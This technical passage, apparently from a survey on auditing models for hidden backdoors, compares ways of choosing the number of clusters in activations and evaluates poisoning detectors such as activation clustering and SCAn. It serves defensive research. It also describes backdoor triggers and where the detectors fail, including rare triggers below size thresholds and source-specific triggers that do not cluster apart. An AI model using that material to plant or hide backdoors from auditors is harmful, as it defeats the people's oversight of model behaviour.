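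The silhouette score, from Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, compares each row's own cluster with the nearest other one. For row i, let a_i be the average distance to the other rows in its cluster, and b_i the average distance to the rows of the closest other cluster. The score is

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i)

and the rule selects the K with the highest average over all rows. It makes no assumption about normality, but it works best when clusters are compact and far apart, and there is no general guarantee that it finds the true K.

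Correctly separating a small group from a large one nearby can lower the average silhouette score. Suppose ordinary inputs form two equal-sized topics 30σ apart in ten dimensions, and a small triggered group lies 6σ from the first topic. With K = 2, the average score is about 0.86. With K = 3, the triggered inputs get their own cluster close to the first topic, and the scores of that topic's inputs fall to about 0.41. The average drops to about 0.63, so choosing the K with the highest average selects K = 2 and merges the triggered inputs into the first topic.

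In high dimensions the score can be close to zero even for groups that an algorithm could recover. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and centers 2.7σ apart, it would be about 0.0004.

### Eigenvalues and stability

Spectral methods have their own rule for choosing the number of clusters K, called the eigengap rule. The graph Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for each separate piece of the similarity graph, and these eigenvalues stay small when the pieces are weakly linked. The rule therefore sorts the eigenvalues in increasing order and selects the K with the largest jump from eigenvalue K to eigenvalue K + 1. However, an isolated outlier is also a separate piece, so it adds one to the count, just as a group of 250 triggered inputs does.

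For a covariance matrix, the auditor instead looks for a drop among the largest eigenvalues. K round groups with the same spread can produce up to K − 1 large eigenvalues, so the auditor usually estimates K as one more than the number of eigenvalues before the drop. This estimate is too low if the groups' centers lie on a line, and too high if ordinary inputs vary strongly in directions unrelated to the groups. A small group may produce no visible drop. In ten dimensions, for example, a group that contains 0.5% of the inputs and is centered 3.7σ from the rest raises one eigenvalue by only about 7%.

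Stability methods cluster different subsamples and check whether the results agree. One version is prediction strength, from Tibshirani and Walther (2005):

1. Split the data in two and cluster each half into K clusters.
2. Assign the rows of the second half to the nearest centers from the first half.
3. For each cluster in the second half, compute the share of its pairs of rows that these centers also put together.
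4. Take the lowest share over all clusters, and select the largest K for which it stays above a threshold such as 0.8.

Taking the lowest share gives a small cluster as much influence as a large one, which helps with rare triggers. But a group of only ten rows has about five in each half, too few to expect the same cluster to appear in both.

A clustering can be stable across subsamples and still have the wrong number of clusters. If a single normal group is much longer in one direction than in the others, k-means with K = 2 cuts it across the middle in every subsample. If the group were perfectly round, the direction of the cut would change from one subsample to the next. K = 2 may also be stable when there are three groups and two are close together, because the algorithm always merges the same pair. Agreement between subsamples therefore shows that the division is reproducible, but it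 is weaker evidence for the number of groups than it may seem.

### Clustering by density

HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, needs no K and makes no assumption about shape. It looks for dense regions with sparser regions between them:

1. For each row, find the distance to its mth nearest neighbor, which is small in dense regions.
2. Replace the distance between two rows by the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and the two neighbor distances from step 1. This moves rows in sparse regions away from all others.
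3. Link all the rows, then remove the links from longest to shortest, so that the data break into pieces.
4. Count a break as a split only if both parts reach a minimum size. Otherwise, treat the smaller part as noise.
5. Keep the pieces that last longest as the links shorten, giving more weight to those with more rows.

The auditor has to choose m and the minimum cluster size. With 50,000 rows and a minimum size of 100, the algorithm misses any trigger that appears in fewer than 0.2% of inputs. This minimum plays the same role as the lower bound on group size in Dmitriev and colleagues' method.

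Density-based methods count peaks, and two groups can share one peak. A normally distributed group containing 0.5% of the data, next to a large group of the same shape, has no peak of its own until it is about 4.3σ away. With a limited sample it must be even farther away, because chance variation creates false peaks. BIC can detect such a group at 3.7σ in ten dimensions because it assumes normal components, so a bulge in the tail can count as evidence of a second group. HDBSCAN relies on distances between rows, so it also depends on compression when the activations have 4,096 dimensions.

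The option to label rows as noise is useful for messy data. But if a trigger is too rare to form a cluster, the triggered inputs may end up labeled as noise, along with garbled text and other oddities.

### Putting a prior on K

Bayesian methods treat K as another unknown. The auditor chooses priors for K and for the shares, means and covariances, then computes the posterior probability of each K given the data. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) describes how to fit such models efficiently. If the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed family, the posterior concentrates on the true K for almost all parameter values, a result the paper credits to Nobile. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that this guarantee fails to hold if the component shapes are even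 slightly wrong.

With limited data, the prior can determine which number of clusters is favored. Celeux and colleagues compared mixtures of three and four components on a standard set of enzyme measurements. The log probability of the data was −74.2 with three components and −74.3 with four, so the data barely distinguished between them. With a prior that favored fewer components, the odds were about 4.5 to 1 in favor of three.

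Miller and Harrison also point out that these models favor clusters of similar size. The effect is usually small for a group of 250 rows. If K = 2 and the prior on the shares is uniform, there is a 1% chance that one group has a share below 0.5%. This amounts to a penalty of about 4.6 units of log-likelihood, compared with 357 for the extra parameters under BIC. The preference for similar sizes could matter for a group of only a few rows.

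A popular alternative is the Dirichlet process mixture, which has infinitely many components, though any finite dataset uses only some of them. The auditor sets a concentration parameter α. Under the prior, row n + 1 starts a new cluster with probability α/(n + α), and otherwise joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to that cluster's size. With α = 1, the expected number of clusters among 50,000 rows is about 11. The model seems well suited to rare behaviors because its prior favors a few large clusters and many tiny ones.

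However, the number of clusters a Dirichlet process mixture finds doesn't converge to the true number. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) fits normal components with the correct variance to data from a single standard normal distribution. The posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0 as the number of data points grows.

The proof compares one cluster with two. Moving a single row into its own cluster makes the model less probable, but there are n rows to choose from, and together these alternatives limit the probability of one cluster to at most about 0.74 as n grows. Clusters of two rows, three rows and so on add further alternatives. After rescaling, small clusters of size k contribute at least about 1/(2k), which sums to infinity over all k. The corresponding quantity for the one-cluster model stays bounded, so the probability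 of one cluster goes to zero.

*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) proves more generally that the posterior doesn't concentrate on the true number of components, including when the components are multivariate normal. In the paper's simulations, the extra clusters were typically tiny. This kind of error is particularly inconvenient for an auditor searching for rare triggers, who can't simply ignore tiny clusters.

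One repair is to put a prior on α instead of fixing it. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) prove that this gives consistency for components that are zero outside a fixed interval and whose centers are farther apart than the length of that interval, so the groups don't overlap. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) says it is unclear whether this extends to multivariate normal components with unknown covariances, the usual choice for clustering. Another repair is to process the fitted mixture afterwards. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends a method by Guha and colleagues that recovers the true number this way.

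### When there may be nothing to find

A model may have no hidden behavior. A rule that can't return K = 1 will give the auditor a second cluster to investigate even when the data contain only one group.

| Rule | Can it return K = 1? | What the auditor has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| AIC, BIC, ICL | Yes | Shape of the components, largest K |
| Gap statistic | Yes | Clustering algorithm, reference data |
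| Elbow statistic | Yes, if no K is significant | Clustering algorithm, reference data |
| Silhouette score | No, since b_i needs a second cluster | Clustering algorithm, distance |
| Eigengap | Yes | Similarity measure and its bandwidth |
| Prediction strength | Yes, since one cluster always agrees with itself | Clustering algorithm, threshold |
| HDBSCAN | Only if the user allows it, in common software | Smallest cluster size, m |
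| Prior on a finite K | Yes | Shape of the components, priors |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Yes, but its probability can go to 0 even when K = 1 is right | Shape of the components, α or a prior on it |

The training-set auditor benefits most from this option, because the clean examples with one label might form a single group. Pérez-Reche describes SigClust, a test for this case that checks whether a split into two clusters is stronger than a single normal distribution would produce. Later versions allow other distributions with a single peak. An auditor who tests many labels also has to correct for the number of tests. With ten clean labels and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the tests are independent.

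For a language model whose prompts cover many topics, K = 1 would be wrong even without a hidden behavior. The auditor needs to know whether the model has a group that a clean model wouldn't have. The auditor could apply the same rule to a trusted model on the same prompts and compare the results. But two models can have different values of K for harmless reasons, and a model with a backdoor can have the same K as a clean one if the triggered group replaces an ordinary group in the count.

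## Why the estimated number depends on the assumed shape

BIC and priors on K recover the true number of groups only if each group has the shape that the model assumes. If the true shape differs, the model is misspecified, and more data makes the estimate worse because the model uses extra components to correct the shapes of groups it has already found.

### The estimate never settles

Cai and colleagues prove this for mixtures with a prior on K. Suppose the data come from a distribution that no finite mixture of the assumed components matches exactly, such as two lopsided groups modeled with normal components. As n grows, the posterior probability of every finite K goes to zero, including the true one. Miller and Harrison had predicted this without proving it. The theorem has two conditions:

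- Mixtures of the assumed components can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution, and the prior gives some probability to mixtures that close.
- The components are well behaved. Small changes in their parameters change them only slightly, different finite mixtures have different densities, and extreme parameters make a component either extremely flat or extremely concentrated.

Normal components with unrestricted means and covariances meet the second condition. The first is mild, since normal mixtures can approximate most smooth densities.

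The proof starts from the fact that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution. But for any fixed K, mixtures with at most K components stay at least some minimum distance from that distribution. If they could get arbitrarily close, then either their parameters would converge, which would make the true distribution such a mixture, contrary to assumption, or some component would become infinitely flat or concentrated, which the true distribution rules out. So as the data grows, the posterior moves to ever larger K, and the estimated number of groups gets worse even though the estimated density keeps improving.

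An upper limit on K doesn't solve the problem. Cai and colleagues simulated data from two groups, each drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. When they allowed at most six components, the posterior concentrated on six.

They also tested gene-expression data with known groups, using normal components that ignored correlations between genes. One dataset had 3,008 mouse brain cells and 558 measurements per cell. With a random subset of 100 cells, the model found the true number of cell types, but the estimate rose with more cells. The same happened with 203 samples of human lung tissue. The theorem concerns unlimited data, so an estimate from a limited sample can still be right, as these were at first. But an auditor without the true labels wouldn't know which sample size gave the right number.

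### One skewed group becomes two, then three

Suppose the activations of a single group vary along one direction, with values that follow a gamma distribution with a skewness of 0.5. This looks like a bell curve with a slightly longer right tail. A normal distribution fits it well but not perfectly, and the average log density falls short of the true value by 0.021 per row. More components reduce the shortfall. Each one adds a share, a mean and a variance, so BIC's penalty rises by 1.5 log n. A rough numerical fit gives these results:

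| Components | Shortfall per row | Sample sizes at which BIC selects this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | Up to about 500 |
| 2 | About 0.003 | About 500 to 6,000 |
| 3 | Below 0.001 | Above about 6,000, until a fourth is worthwhile |

Miller and Dunson (2015) explain in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* that with enough rows, even a tiny improvement per row outweighs a penalty that grows only with log n.

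The extra components can also displace a real hidden group. With 50,000 rows, using a second component to fit this skew raises the log-likelihood by about 900. By the earlier rough calculation, a component for 250 triggered rows at a distance of 4σ would raise it by only about 680. With K = 2, the best fit would therefore split the ordinary group in two and leave the triggered inputs without their own component.

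### Are activations normal within a group?

Some activations can't be exactly normal. A layer that ends with a ReLU, for example, outputs many exact zeros. For language models, the most detailed evidence comes from Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*. They describe activations with a mixture of factor analyzers, a Gaussian mixture in which each component varies mainly along a few directions of its own. An activation from component k is

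x = μ_k + W_k z + noise

where μ_k is the component's center, z is a short vector of standard normal numbers, and W_k has one column for each main direction. The covariance is W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all components share. With ten directions and d = 4,096, a component has about 45,000 parameters, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance matrix.

They trained 12 of these mixtures on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per mixture. They set K, the number of components, to about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 to compare scales, and used no rule to select it. They gave each component ten directions as a compromise between detail and the compute needed for training.

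The components are far from round. When Shafran and colleagues replaced each activation with its nearest k-means center, the squared error was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high as with a mixture of the same size. If the components were round, the mixture's ten extra directions, out of thousands, would reduce the error by less than half a percent. This comparison doesn't test whether the stretched components are normally distributed, though.

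Some components were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Many themes were spread over several components. For each of 670 components from the mixtures with K of about 8,000, the researchers asked a language model whether the three nearest neighbors shared its theme. At least one did for 61% of the components, and all three did for 20%. One neighborhood covered emotions, with separate components for happiness and surprise.

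Emotions could be one curved group that the mixture covers with several normal distributions, or several real groups that lie close together. We can't tell which from the fitted density, because the same density can be divided into components in different ways. Aragam and colleagues, for example, showed three ways to group three normal distributions into two components.

No value of K stood out either. In the later Llama layer, the reconstruction error fell by 20% from the smallest mixture to the middle one and by another 12% from the middle to the largest. Larger mixtures were not consistently better for steering, which pushes the model's output toward a theme by moving its activations toward a component's center. Shafran and colleagues suggest that extra components may mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones. If so, K describes how finely the auditor divides the activations, and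 there may be no single true number to find.

The mixtures also assign an activation to an existing component when it comes from a region that was rare or absent in the training data, even if no component fits it well. An input with a rare trigger could therefore end up in an ordinary component, where only its large reconstruction error would look unusual.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to fit too many components and then merge them. *Dendrogram of mixing measures* (Do, Do and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for merging with images of the ten handwritten digits, for which BIC selects about 100 normal components, probably because people write each digit in several styles. The paper's method builds a tree by repeatedly merging the closest pair of components, taking their shares into account, and then uses a criterion to select a level of the tree. If the data are a finite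 mixture of the assumed components, the criterion finds the true number as the sample grows. There is no such guarantee for misspecified models, although the criterion was more robust than others in the paper's simulations. It also penalizes components that have small shares or lie close to others, so it could merge a rare triggered group into an ordinary one.

The auditor can also report the whole tree instead of one number. This preserves groups within groups, but the auditor still has to decide how far down the tree to read.

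More flexible components reduce the need for corrections. With heavier tails, for example, a few extreme rows no longer need their own component. However, *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) notes that such methods require the number of clusters in advance. Flexible components can also absorb a hidden group. If a group contains 0.5% of the data and lies 6σ away in one dimension, giving it its own normal component improves the log-likelihood by about 18 for each of its rows, before subtracting 5.3 for the group's small share. With t-distributed components with four degrees of freedom, the improvement is only about 5, which is less than the 5.3 subtracted, so the extra component isn't worthwhile even before BIC's penalty.

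We can also build each group from several normal components, but Celeux and colleagues note that this brings back the ambiguity about which components belong together. The theorem still applies to flexible shapes unless they are exactly right. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) uses skewed components for cell measurements and still adds a second remedy, because the samples are so large that small misfits matter.

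That second remedy is coarsening, which Miller and Dunson introduced. Instead of assuming that the model generated the data exactly, they assume that it generated data close to what was observed. In practice, this means raising the likelihood to the power

1 / (1 + n/α)

so that the model behaves as if it had at most α rows. They tested it on two skewed groups with up to 10,000 rows. The ordinary posterior favored more and more normal components, while the coarsened one with α = 100 continued to favor two.

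The user has to choose α, which is hard when a group is rare. With α = 100, a group of 250 rows among 50,000 counts as only half a row, too few for the model to detect it. With α = 10,000, the rare group counts as about 42 rows, but the effective sample size rises to about 8,300, which is enough for BIC to split the skewed group above into three.

A newer method, from *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), applies a tolerance ρ to each component separately. It fits a mixture for each K and measures how far the rows in each component depart from that component's assumed shape. It ignores departures up to ρ, adds up the excess over all components, and selects the smallest K with the lowest total. As n grows, it finds the true number of groups if ρ equals the largest misfit of any true group and every smaller K fits clearly worse.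 The user has to estimate ρ from similar data with known groups, or look for a K that stays best over a wide range of tolerances.

In a test on 80 gene-expression datasets, the method's estimate was off by 2.4 cell types on average and wrong in 85% of cases, which was still the best result of the six methods compared. The groups in each dataset were equal in size, and finding such groups is easier than finding a rare trigger. On a different kind of cell data, the best tolerance was 1.16, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average difference in log density). Leaving out a 0.5% group at 6σ would increase the misfit of the component that covers it by at most about 0.06, so with a tolerance of 1.16 the method could easily accept a component with a triggered group inside it. Li and colleagues also warn that the sample size needed to estimate this divergence generally grows exponentially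 with the number of dimensions.

### Does the auditor need the right number?

Extra clusters may do no harm as long as each hidden group gets its own, and GEORGE, a method for finding hidden subgroups in a classifier's data, over-clusters on purpose. Over-clustering can help k-means separate small groups. With K = 2, k-means missed a 0.5% group closer than about 12σ because splitting the ordinary rows in half reduced the squared error more than separating the group would have. As the ordinary clusters get smaller, splitting them further reduces the error less, while separating the triggered group reduces it as much as before. By the same rough calculation, a 0.5% group at 6σ gets its own cluster once the ordinary rows form about four clusters, and a 0.05% group at the same distance gets its own once they form about 36.

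Reading 25 inputs from each of 40 clusters means reading 1,000 inputs, which one person can do in a few hours. But the figure of 40 clusters assumes that all the ordinary rows form one round group. A language model's activations cover thousands of themes, and clustering can split these into many clusters before it separates out a rare trigger. With 32,000 clusters, the auditor would have to read 800,000 inputs, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

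A language model could do most of this reading, as GPT-5-mini did for Shafran and colleagues. It matched human readers perfectly when classifying 29 components as broad or narrow. The human readers often disagreed about whether the variation inside a component concerned meaning or grammar. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.29 with each other and 0.44 with the model. Recognizing an unknown trigger is probably harder than either task. Wrongly flagging 1% of 32,000 ordinary clusters would produce about 320 false leads.

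Over-clustering is therefore a reasonable way to search when the auditor has the resources to check the false leads. But if the search turns up three triggers, the auditor can't tell from the number of clusters whether there is a fourth, so the method provides no basis for deciding when to stop.

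## Two-cluster tests on poisoned classifiers

The training-set auditor has a label for each example, so they can avoid choosing K by taking one label at a time and checking whether its activations form one group or two. Two groups might mean that an attacker has added triggered inputs to that label. The best-known test of this kind is activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues.

### How activation clustering works

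The method has six steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activation of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by the label that the classifier predicts. A backdoored classifier gives triggered examples the label that the attacker chose, so they end up under that label.
4. Reduce each label's activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
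5. Run k-means with K = 2 on each label.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

Chen and colleagues chose these settings by testing alternatives. Independent component analysis worked better than principal component analysis, and using six, ten or fourteen components gave about the same results. They also tried Gaussian mixtures and two other clustering methods, but k-means gave the best combination of speed and accuracy.

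K-means also splits clean data in two, so the last step, deciding whether either cluster is poisoned, matters as much as the clustering. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to do it.

The simplest test compares the sizes of the two clusters. K-means tends to split a clean label into roughly equal halves, while poison usually makes up a minority of its label. For example, an auditor who assumes the attacker poisoned at most 20% of any label would flag any cluster below that size.

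The auditor can also use the silhouette score. A high average suggests two real groups, and the smaller one is then suspected to be poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, though an auditor with trusted data can calibrate a better one.

The third check, exclusionary reclassification, costs more computing time. The auditor removes a cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and has it classify the removed examples. The new network has never seen the trigger, so it should classify poisoned examples by their real content. The score is

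l / p

where l is the number of removed examples that get their own label back, and p is the number that get the most common other label. A score below 1 marks the cluster as poison. In the film-review case, the new network classified 95% of the suspect "negative" reviews as positive.

### Results on digits, road signs and reviews

In the main test on handwritten digits, a mark in the corner of an image made the network classify each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. With 10% of each label poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with an F1 of 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for clustering the raw pixels. With 33% poisoned, clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 of 86%. Activation clustering made no errors on film reviews, or on road signs with 15% or 33% of a label poisoned. The researchers could not plant a working backdoor in the road-sign network with 10%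 or less poisoned, so they could not test the clustering at those levels.

If a label covers several kinds of input, k-means might separate those kinds instead of separating poisoned inputs from clean ones. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one label, "7+", and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. The F1 was 99.68%. They also used marked stop signs and speed limit signs to poison the label for warning signs, which covers everything from pedestrian crossings to road dips. The method made no errors in that test.

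Their explanation is that the network had to learn to tell 4s from 7s, which have different labels, but never had to tell 7s from 8s. The activations of marked 4s stayed close to those of ordinary 4s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another. If this is right, much of the method's success depends on the labels used in training. A language model learns many distinctions that no auditor has labeled, so its ordinary inputs may form clusters as distinct as the poisoned ones.

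The poisoned groups were also large, making up at least 9% of the examples with their label. Separating a 10% group reduces the total squared distance about 18 times as much as separating a 0.5% group at the same distance, so these results are weak evidence about rare triggers.

### Telling a poisoned label from a clean one

Chen and colleagues tried the three checks on ten labels, each with and without poison. The table gives the silhouette score and the share of examples in the smaller cluster.

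| Label | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 47% |
| Digit 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 15% | 42% |
| Digit 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 15% | 43% |
| Digit 3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 15% | 44% |
| Digit 4 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 15% | 30% |
| Digit 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 15% | 37% |
| Digits 7+ | 0.15 | 0.11 | 15% | 30% |
| Speed limit signs | 0.13 | 0.11 | 15% | 37% |
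| Warning signs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 29% | 45% |
| Negative reviews | 0.30 | 0.07 | 9% | 44% |

The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean labels overlap. A threshold of 0.12 flags eight of the ten poisoned labels and no clean ones. Lowering it to 0.10 flags a ninth but also three clean labels, and raising it to 0.15 misses three poisoned ones. The warning signs score 0.09 with and without poison, although the paper's text describes the poisoned scores as consistently higher. Cluster size doesn't distinguish the poisoned warning signs either, because they split 29 to 71 and two clean labels split 30 to 70.

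For comparison, splitting points from a single spherical normal distribution in half in ten dimensions gives a silhouette score of about 0.06. The poisoned digit 2 scores only slightly higher, although k-means separated the marked images almost perfectly. An accurate clustering can therefore have a low score. Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic to choose between one cluster and two, but found it "largely unsuccessful".

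Exclusionary reclassification worked best, with scores of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so the suggested threshold of 1 classified all 20 cases correctly. It also indicates which class the poisoned examples came from, which helps in repairing the model. Chen and colleagues relabeled the marked digits with their real classes and continued training for 14 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 80 for training from scratch. The error rate on a mix of clean and marked digits fell from about a third to less than 2%.

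However, exclusionary reclassification works only if the poisoned examples have false labels. If an attacker adds a trigger to images but keeps their correct labels, the new network will return those labels. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) points out the same weakness in another defense that relies on reclassifying suspicious examples. An auditor who has prompts without labels can't use the check.

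### Why two clusters don't give a count

Activation clustering classifies each label as poisoned or clean. The number of flagged labels need not match the number of triggers or behaviors. In the main digit test, a single mark led to poison under all ten labels, so the count would be ten. In the 7+ test, marked images of three different digits fell into one cluster, so they count as one. Whether the attacker planted one behavior or several in these cases depends on how we define a behavior, which clustering can't determine.

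The total also can't exceed the number of labels, so for a film-review classifier with two labels, the method would report at most two poisoned labels even if an attacker had planted twenty triggers. If two unrelated triggers lead to the same label, k-means with K = 2 might put both triggered groups in one cluster, or separate the larger group and leave the other among the ordinary inputs. The auditor could remove the first cluster and repeat the test, but would need a reliable rule for when to stop. Some later methods estimate K within each label instead.

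### Triggers that work on only one class

Activation clustering assumes that a trigger strongly affects the activations, whatever else the input contains. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) confirmed this for conventional backdoors in *Demon in the Variant*. When they put the trigger on images that belonged to none of the classes, the network gave at least 98.7% of them the attacker's label. Because the trigger alone was enough to produce that label, triggered images had similar activations, separate from those of ordinary images.

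A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from one class or a few. For example, a face-recognition system might mistake an administrator for the chief executive when the administrator wears a certain pair of glasses, but still recognize everyone else who wears them. The network then has to combine the trigger with the person's features. Tang and colleagues plotted the activations along the top two principal components and found that the triggered images no longer formed a separate cloud but were mixed in with the ordinary images of the target class.

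"Demon in the Variant" introduces SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) and compares it with activation clustering on 1,376 backdoored networks that classify 43 kinds of traffic sign and 320 that classify CIFAR-10 images. Each kind of trigger has its own set of networks. The table shows how many clean labels each method would flag at thresholds that catch 95% or 99% of the poisoned ones.

| Method and share caught | Traffic signs, trigger works on any class | Traffic signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, trigger works on any class | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
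|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, 95% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Activation clustering, 99% | 0% | 90.6% | 0% | 47.8% |
| SCAn, 95% | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn, 99% | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

A traffic-sign network with one poisoned label has 42 clean ones. At the 95% setting, activation clustering would falsely flag about 33 of them, while SCAn would flag one clean label in every 16 networks. Tang and colleagues judged the clusters by silhouette scores and did not report results for exclusionary reclassification, which probably wouldn't have helped much because it works only if k-means has already put most of the triggered images in one cluster.

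### Testing one group against two with a shared covariance

SCAn succeeds because it uses information from all the labels to examine each one. It models an activation as

x = μ + e

where μ is the center of the input's class and e is normally distributed variation with covariance C. Tang and colleagues assume that C is the same for every class. For faces, this means that smiles, poses and lighting change the activation in much the same way whoever is in the picture. A poisoned label then has two centers, one for the ordinary images and one for the triggered ones, but the same C around both.

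The method works as follows:

1. Estimate C from clean images of all classes, using a form of EM.
2. For each label in the suspect data, divide the activations into two groups much as k-means does, but measure distance relative to C.
3. Compute how much better two centers fit than one.
4. Flag labels for which the improvement is unusually large compared with the other labels.

For step 3, let μ be the center of the whole label and μ_i the center of the group that activation x_i ends up in. The improvement is

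J = Σ_i [(x_i − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x_i − μ) − (x_i − μ_i)ᵀC⁻¹(x_i − μ_i)]

which is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between two groups and one.

Measuring distance relative to C can reveal groups that k-means would miss on the original activations. Suppose ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and a trigger shifts 30% of a label's activations by 6 in the second direction. Splitting the original activations in half along the first direction reduces the average squared distance to the cluster center by about 64, while separating the triggered group reduces it by only 7.6, so k-means splits along the first direction. Rescaling by C makes both standard deviations 1. The split along the first direction then reduces the average squared distance by only 0.64, while separating the triggered group still reduces it by 7.6.

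Independent component analysis usually rescales the data too, but it uses the covariance of all the data with the suspect label, which shrinks the gap between the groups. SPECTRE avoids this with a robust estimate of the covariance, and SCAn with an estimate from clean data. The low error rates in the table suggest that source-specific triggers leave the two groups separated, but in directions that the simpler method doesn't weight properly.

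J is positive even for a clean label, because two centers always fit at least as well as one. Tang and colleagues therefore score each label by subtracting the median J across labels and dividing by a robust measure of spread (1.4826 times the median absolute deviation). They flag labels that score above e², or about 7.4. They justify this partly with the chi-squared theory for likelihood ratios, which doesn't hold for mixtures. The score doesn't depend on that theory, since it only compares labels with one another. But their claim that the chance of a false alarm is below one in a billion requires J to be roughly normal across clean labels.

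### How much clean data SCAn needs

SCAn needs a small amount of trusted data. Tang and colleagues started with clean images equal to 10% of the dataset and found that 0.3% was enough when there was one poisoned label. The method still worked when up to 17% of the trusted images in each class were contaminated.

SCAn needs more clean data as the number of hidden behaviors grows. In another test on traffic signs, each trigger led to a different label. With clean images equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss poisoned labels at eight triggers. With 18%, it could handle 21 poisoned labels out of 43. More clean data can't help once more than half the labels are poisoned, because the median then no longer represents a clean label. Tang and colleagues argue that such an attack would be noticeable. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it reduced the network's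 ordinary accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the triggers' success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%.

SCAn can also check new inputs one at a time after training, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more. If a trigger appears in one input out of 100,000, collecting 50 triggered images would take about five million inputs.

Natural subgroups also raise the score. In a face-recognition dataset, labels for people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean labels, though well below the poisoned ones. The assumption of a shared covariance can also fail. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* reports that SCAn doesn't detect triggers that vary between inputs, probably because they change the spread of the poisoned label.

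### False alarms on clean data

An auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists needs to know how often a test raises a false alarm on clean data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) measured this for a version of activation clustering that uses principal component analysis. The test flags the smaller of a label's two clusters if it holds at most 35% of the label's images. It flagged nothing in five training runs on clean chest X-rays. On clean CIFAR-10 images, five runs differed only in their random seeds. The test flagged nothing in three of them, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. Tamang hasn't confirmed why, but suggests that some networks may separate visual subtypes within a label.

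Tamang also varied the amount of poisoned data. All the poisoned examples have the same label, so they make up a much larger share of that label's examples than of the whole training set.

| Dataset | Poison in the training set | Poison in the target label | Poisoned images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% |
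| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% |

The size rule probably explains the last row. When half of a label's images are poisoned, an accurate clustering splits them into two equal clusters, so neither falls below 35%. Tamang confirmed that the method flagged no images in those runs, but did not check whether k-means had separated the poisoned images from the clean ones.

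Spectral signatures, which score images by their distance from the label's mean along one direction, also fell to an AUROC of 0.545 in that case. Tamang doesn't explain the drop, but one likely reason is that the mean of two equal groups lies halfway between them, so poisoned and clean images get similar scores.

### Hidden behaviors that nobody planted

A classifier can also have hidden conditional behaviors without being poisoned. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models and found 315 "natural backdoors", fixed changes that make a model misclassify many inputs. In one film-review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of test reviews.

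Tao and colleagues then tested activation clustering on ImageNet classifiers with natural backdoors. For each label, they compared the silhouette score of a set of clean images with that of a set that also contained triggered images. The two kinds of set were indistinguishable at low scores, and many of the highest scores came from clean sets. They conclude that natural backdoors use features the network has learned for its normal task, so triggered images don't stand out. Two-cluster tests may therefore work mainly on planted behaviors, and perhaps only on those whose triggers the network handles separately from everything else.

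### Subtle triggers and recent versions

Some planted triggers also leave poisoned and ordinary activations too close together for k-means to separate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes experiments by Xiang and colleagues in which a single altered pixel was enough to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, but the two groups of activations didn't separate well.

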